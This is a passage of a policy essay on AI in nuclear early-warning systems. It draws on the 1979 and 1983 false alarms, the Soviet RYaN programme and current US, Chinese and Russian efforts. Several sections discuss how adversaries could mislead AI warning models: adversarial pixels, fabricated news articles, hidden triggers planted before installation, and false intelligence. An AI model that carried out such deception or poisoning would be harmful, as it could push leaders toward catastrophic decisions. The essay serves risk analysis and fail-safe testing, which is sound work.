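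Even when it works correctly, AI can weaken independent confirmation by fusing data from different sensors into a single score. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. A satellite reports a signal that is 100 million times as likely in an attack as otherwise, while the radar detects nothing, a result 20 times less likely in an attack than otherwise. Combining these figures gives odds of 5 to 1 in favor of an attack, or a score of 83%. A fused system with an 80% threshold would raise an alarm, but a rule requiring both sensors to agree would not. The score is correct only if the inputs are, and the figure of 100 million is valid only if nobody has tampered with the satellite data.

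### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar crews, who had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack. The false attack came from a training scenario running on the live warning computer.

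The error was accidental, but an intruder with access to that computer could have produced the same picture deliberately. The matching screens at several headquarters were not independent confirmation, because they all displayed data from one source. A check that bypassed the computer and went back to the sensors exposed the error. That check would be harder in a system that gave crews only a single combined score.

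On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts how the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided it was probably a false alarm. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm.

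Petrov's case shows that a natural effect can fool one type of sensor, and that human judgement can catch the mistake. It is less reassuring about deliberate deception, because Petrov was suspicious of an attack that looked implausible, and an adversary would try to make a fake attack look plausible. The 1979 scenario looked plausible because trainers had written it to resemble a real attack. Petrov's reasoning would not have exposed it, but a check with the radars did.

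### RYaN and the search for everyday signs

The Soviet RYaN programme, whose name is a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", looked for signs of war long before any launch. From 1981, Moscow told its intelligence officers abroad to report on everyday indicators. In London, these included how many windows were lit at night in the Ministry of Defence and the price paid to blood donors. (British donors give blood for free.)

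Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe in them. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence. According to a 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board, the KGB also had a computer model that combined about 40,000 weighted factors to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. A figure below 40% was supposed to mean dangerous inferiority, and by 1984 the figure was 45%.

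RYaN's errors came from Soviet assumptions and incentives, with no known deliberate deception. But an adversary who learned the list of indicators could have manipulated many of them at almost no cost, for example by leaving office lights on at night. A modern model that searches news and official statements for signs of war has the same weakness, and the experiments with fabricated news suggest it would be easy to exploit.

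This slower kind of warning matters because it affects how people interpret a sensor alarm. Suppose an alarm is 10,000 times as likely during a real attack as when there is none. If leaders think the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, the alarm raises it to only 1%. If false intelligence has already convinced them that the chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to 91%. An adversary, or a third country that wants two rivals to fight, could therefore make an accidental alarm far more dangerous by planting false intelligence, without tampering with satellites or radars.

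### What the United States, China and Russia are doing

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that AI and automation have been integral to nuclear systems for decades. The same institute's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites an estimate that American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of more than 200 systems, including those for early warning. It is unclear how much modern machine learning these systems contain.

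In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI targeting work, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. However, he considered indirect use, through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, "all but certain". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says that AI is already being applied to some parts of NC3. The two accounts may differ partly because they define direct use differently. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that at the Pentagon, nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work, though work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued.

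The clearest evidence on missile warning is a request for proposals due by 24 September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* asks companies for AI that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into a picture of space and missile threats. The software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts should support three levels of human involvement: an analyst takes part in each decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the process is automated. The software must also show its reasoning, its confidence and where its data came from.

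This request shows only what the Pentagon wants. It doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents it mainly as a tool for missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. It is reasonable to infer that the output would also reach people who advise on nuclear decisions. Congress has been less eager. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the Senate's version of the annual defence act would have required faster development of an AI platform for early warning among missile defence systems, but Congress left this out of the final act.

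The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict when an adversary is about to launch, so that the United States could stop the missiles on the ground. If that is right, this use deserves more attention than AI in radar stations, because before a launch there is no exhaust to detect and no missile in flight to track, so the usual confirmation by two sensors is impossible.

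China now has the sensors for such confirmation. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a December 2025 US Defense Department assessment that China uses infrared satellites and several large radars to detect incoming missiles so that it can strike back before they land. Gebara (2026), in testimony to Congress, also described a Chinese shift towards launch on warning, though both accounts are American assessments of a rival.

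The evidence about Chinese AI is weaker. Richter and Tom found papers from 2017 onwards in which researchers linked to the Chinese military combine data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles, some of them with AI. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed threats, while American analysts worried more about false alarms. Richter and Tom infer from this, and from a general emphasis on fast reaction, that China probably doesn't insist on two independent confirmations. That may be right, though they say high confidence is impossible. Research papers don't show what a military has installed, and a country can combine data for speed while still checking each sensor separately.

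Least is known about Russia. It operates warning satellites and a ring of large radars, and Russian officers have said that it still has Perimeter, a Soviet-era system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack destroys the leadership. Perimeter is an older kind of automation, and there is no good public evidence that Russia uses machine learning in missile warning. Russia's sensors are also vulnerable to simple physical attack. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir. Losing a radar can leave Russia unable to confirm a satellite alarm from the direction it covered.

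### The argument that AI raises the risk

The argument that an adversary could use AI warning to bring about a nuclear crisis has four premises:

1. Adversaries can reach the inputs.
2. The model will respond to the false data.
3. Leaders will rely on its output.
4. They will not have time to discover the error.

All four conditions have to hold in the same crisis. They are not independent, since leaders who are short of time are also more likely to rely on the machine. If each had a one in ten chance, all four would therefore hold together more often than the once in 10,000 attempts expected if they were independent.

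### Can adversaries reach the inputs?

Faking an attack through the sensors alone would be extremely hard. The deceiver would need heat sources as bright as rocket engines, moving along the right path in view of two satellites, followed several minutes later by matching radar echoes. The easiest way to produce all this is to launch a real rocket. In January 1995, Russian warning crews briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile.

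Adversaries can more easily mislead a warning system through its computers and suppliers. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, U.S. Strategic Command's concerns include adversaries trying to compromise hardware, software and firmware so they can shape or delay decisions at critical moments.

Isolating nuclear networks from the internet, the defence usually cited, would stop a model from searching the web for planted articles, but not a hidden trigger already in the model when technicians install it. Isolation also did not stop Stuxnet. A false story can still enter through an authorised channel if analysts feed the network intelligence reports based on public news.

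A state has little reason to cause a false alarm by faking its own nuclear attack, because it would risk retaliation. A third country or a group that wants two nuclear powers to fight is more likely to try this. A state planning a real first strike would want the warning system to miss it, but the victim's submarines could still retaliate, so even a perfect deception might gain the attacker very little.

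### Will the model respond?

Earlier experiments showed that altered pixels can mislead image detectors and that a single invented article can reverse many AI forecasts. Messmer adds that there is little data from nuclear crises, so a model trained on other crises may misread the signals.

A model that recognises a rocket's exhaust is very different from one that analyses news reports. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses measurements such as an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect when unusual readings come from a faulty sensor, which might have helped Petrov.

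These gains are plausible, but nobody has published results for a working system. They would also be hard to prove to the standard that nuclear warning needs. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missiles detected in a quiet shift at the main US satellite station, so about 10,000 launches a year may be available for testing. A year without errors would show an error rate below about 1 in 3,300. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million error-free launches, or 300 years.

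Testing an AI warning system on ordinary launches would show only that it recognises ordinary launches. No one has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test on simulations, and an adversary can choose a deception that the simulations left out. The argument that an adversary could mislead the system is fairly weak for a narrow detector of rocket exhausts and strong for a language model used to assess an enemy's intentions.

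### Will leaders rely on it?

The history of nuclear alarms is more encouraging than laboratory studies of automation bias. Crews in 1979 and Petrov in 1983 both doubted their computers. According to figures cited by Hayes, American crews held many more meetings to evaluate possible threats in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s, but people screened out almost all of these threats at lower levels, and only six events went on to a threat assessment conference, a more serious stage.

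This record comes from crews who often saw false alarms and could question the sensor operators, whereas a president would hear a short briefing. Shanahan warns that leaders may not even know that AI has shaped the intelligence behind the briefing, and proposes that anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment supporting nuclear options should have to disclose it. The proposal is sensible and would take little effort, though a general disclosure has the same weakness as a general label on AI-written reports.

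Greater accuracy could also make crews less sceptical. Petrov distrusted his system partly because it was new. An officer whose AI has been right for ten years would find it harder to say that it is wrong.

### Is there time to check?

In the submarine case above, only three minutes remain after radar confirmation. Organisations also drop safeguards under such pressure. The network that warns troops of short-range missiles normally requires an operator to take two separate actions to release a report, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis.

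Messmer argues that faster analysis by AI could give leaders more time to deliberate and find ways to de-escalate. If crews needed two minutes to compare the satellite and radar data and AI did it in five seconds, leaders who had only three minutes would gain almost two more. But AI can't slow the missile or make it rise above a radar's horizon sooner.

AI can process warning data faster, but whether leaders would use the extra minutes to think depends on policy. A military that values speed may use them to launch sooner. Richter and Tom describe a Chinese official who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command procedures. Faster processing also helps an adversary who supplies false data, because the data reaches the leader before anyone has phoned a radar station to check it.

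An adversary seems very unlikely to provoke a nuclear launch by deceiving an AI warning system with a fabricated missile attack. Deception seems more plausible in the days before a possible launch, when models may summarise intelligence from sources where an adversary can plant false information. Analysts have time to check those summaries, but they may not realise that they need to.

### What promises of human control cover

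In a 2022 UN working paper, France, Britain and the United States said they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join either statement.

The Biden–Xi agreement is not binding, and no outsider can inspect a nuclear command post to verify it. It still has some value because it rules out a machine that launches weapons by itself, which is the simplest and worst design. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that American officers also say a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons.

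A leader who launches because of a false alarm would still be keeping the promise of human control. Humans had full control in 1979 and 1983, and the danger came from false computer warnings. The word "informing" in the 2022 paper could cover warning systems, but the paper doesn't mention AI. Shanahan notes that similar wording was in a draft of the US declaration on military AI but not in the final version. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI makes events move too fast for them to manage without it.

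### What fail-safe reviews could test

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, wants every nuclear state to conduct a fail-safe review, an independent examination of how its nuclear forces could be used by accident, without authority or by mistake. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) describes how an American commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick authorised more than 50 safety steps in 1992. Three decades later, Congress ordered a new review that included attack warning systems. That review ended in 2024, and Congress received a briefing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*.

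A state can carry out such a review without a treaty or foreign inspectors, which makes this the most practical proposal. But AI has changed so much since 2024 that the American review is probably out of date on the subject. Many familiar fail-safe measures also don't protect against false warnings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives as examples coded locks, physical safety switches and the rule that no one person can launch a weapon. These prevent unauthorised and accidental use, but they don't stop a president from giving a valid order because of a false warning.

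A review of an AI warning system should therefore test the warnings it produces. Reviewers could recreate the 1979 accident by feeding realistic simulated attack data into an offline copy of the system and timing how long crews take to recognize that the attack is false. They could then corrupt only the satellite data and check whether crews can still tell that the radar shows nothing. Richter and Tom suggest that separate assessments for each type of sensor would indicate that China keeps independent confirmation, and reviewers in any country could look for the same sign. An AI system that can show only a single score combining data from all the sensors should not count as either of the two confirmations.

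States could reassure one another by describing these safeguards. Hayes wants nuclear powers to share their warning procedures, since they lack even a common vocabulary for discussing a false alarm. But a detailed description would also help anyone trying to cause a false alarm. Governments could disclose that they require two independent confirmations, and could agree on whom to call when an alarm looks wrong, while keeping their thresholds and data sources secret.
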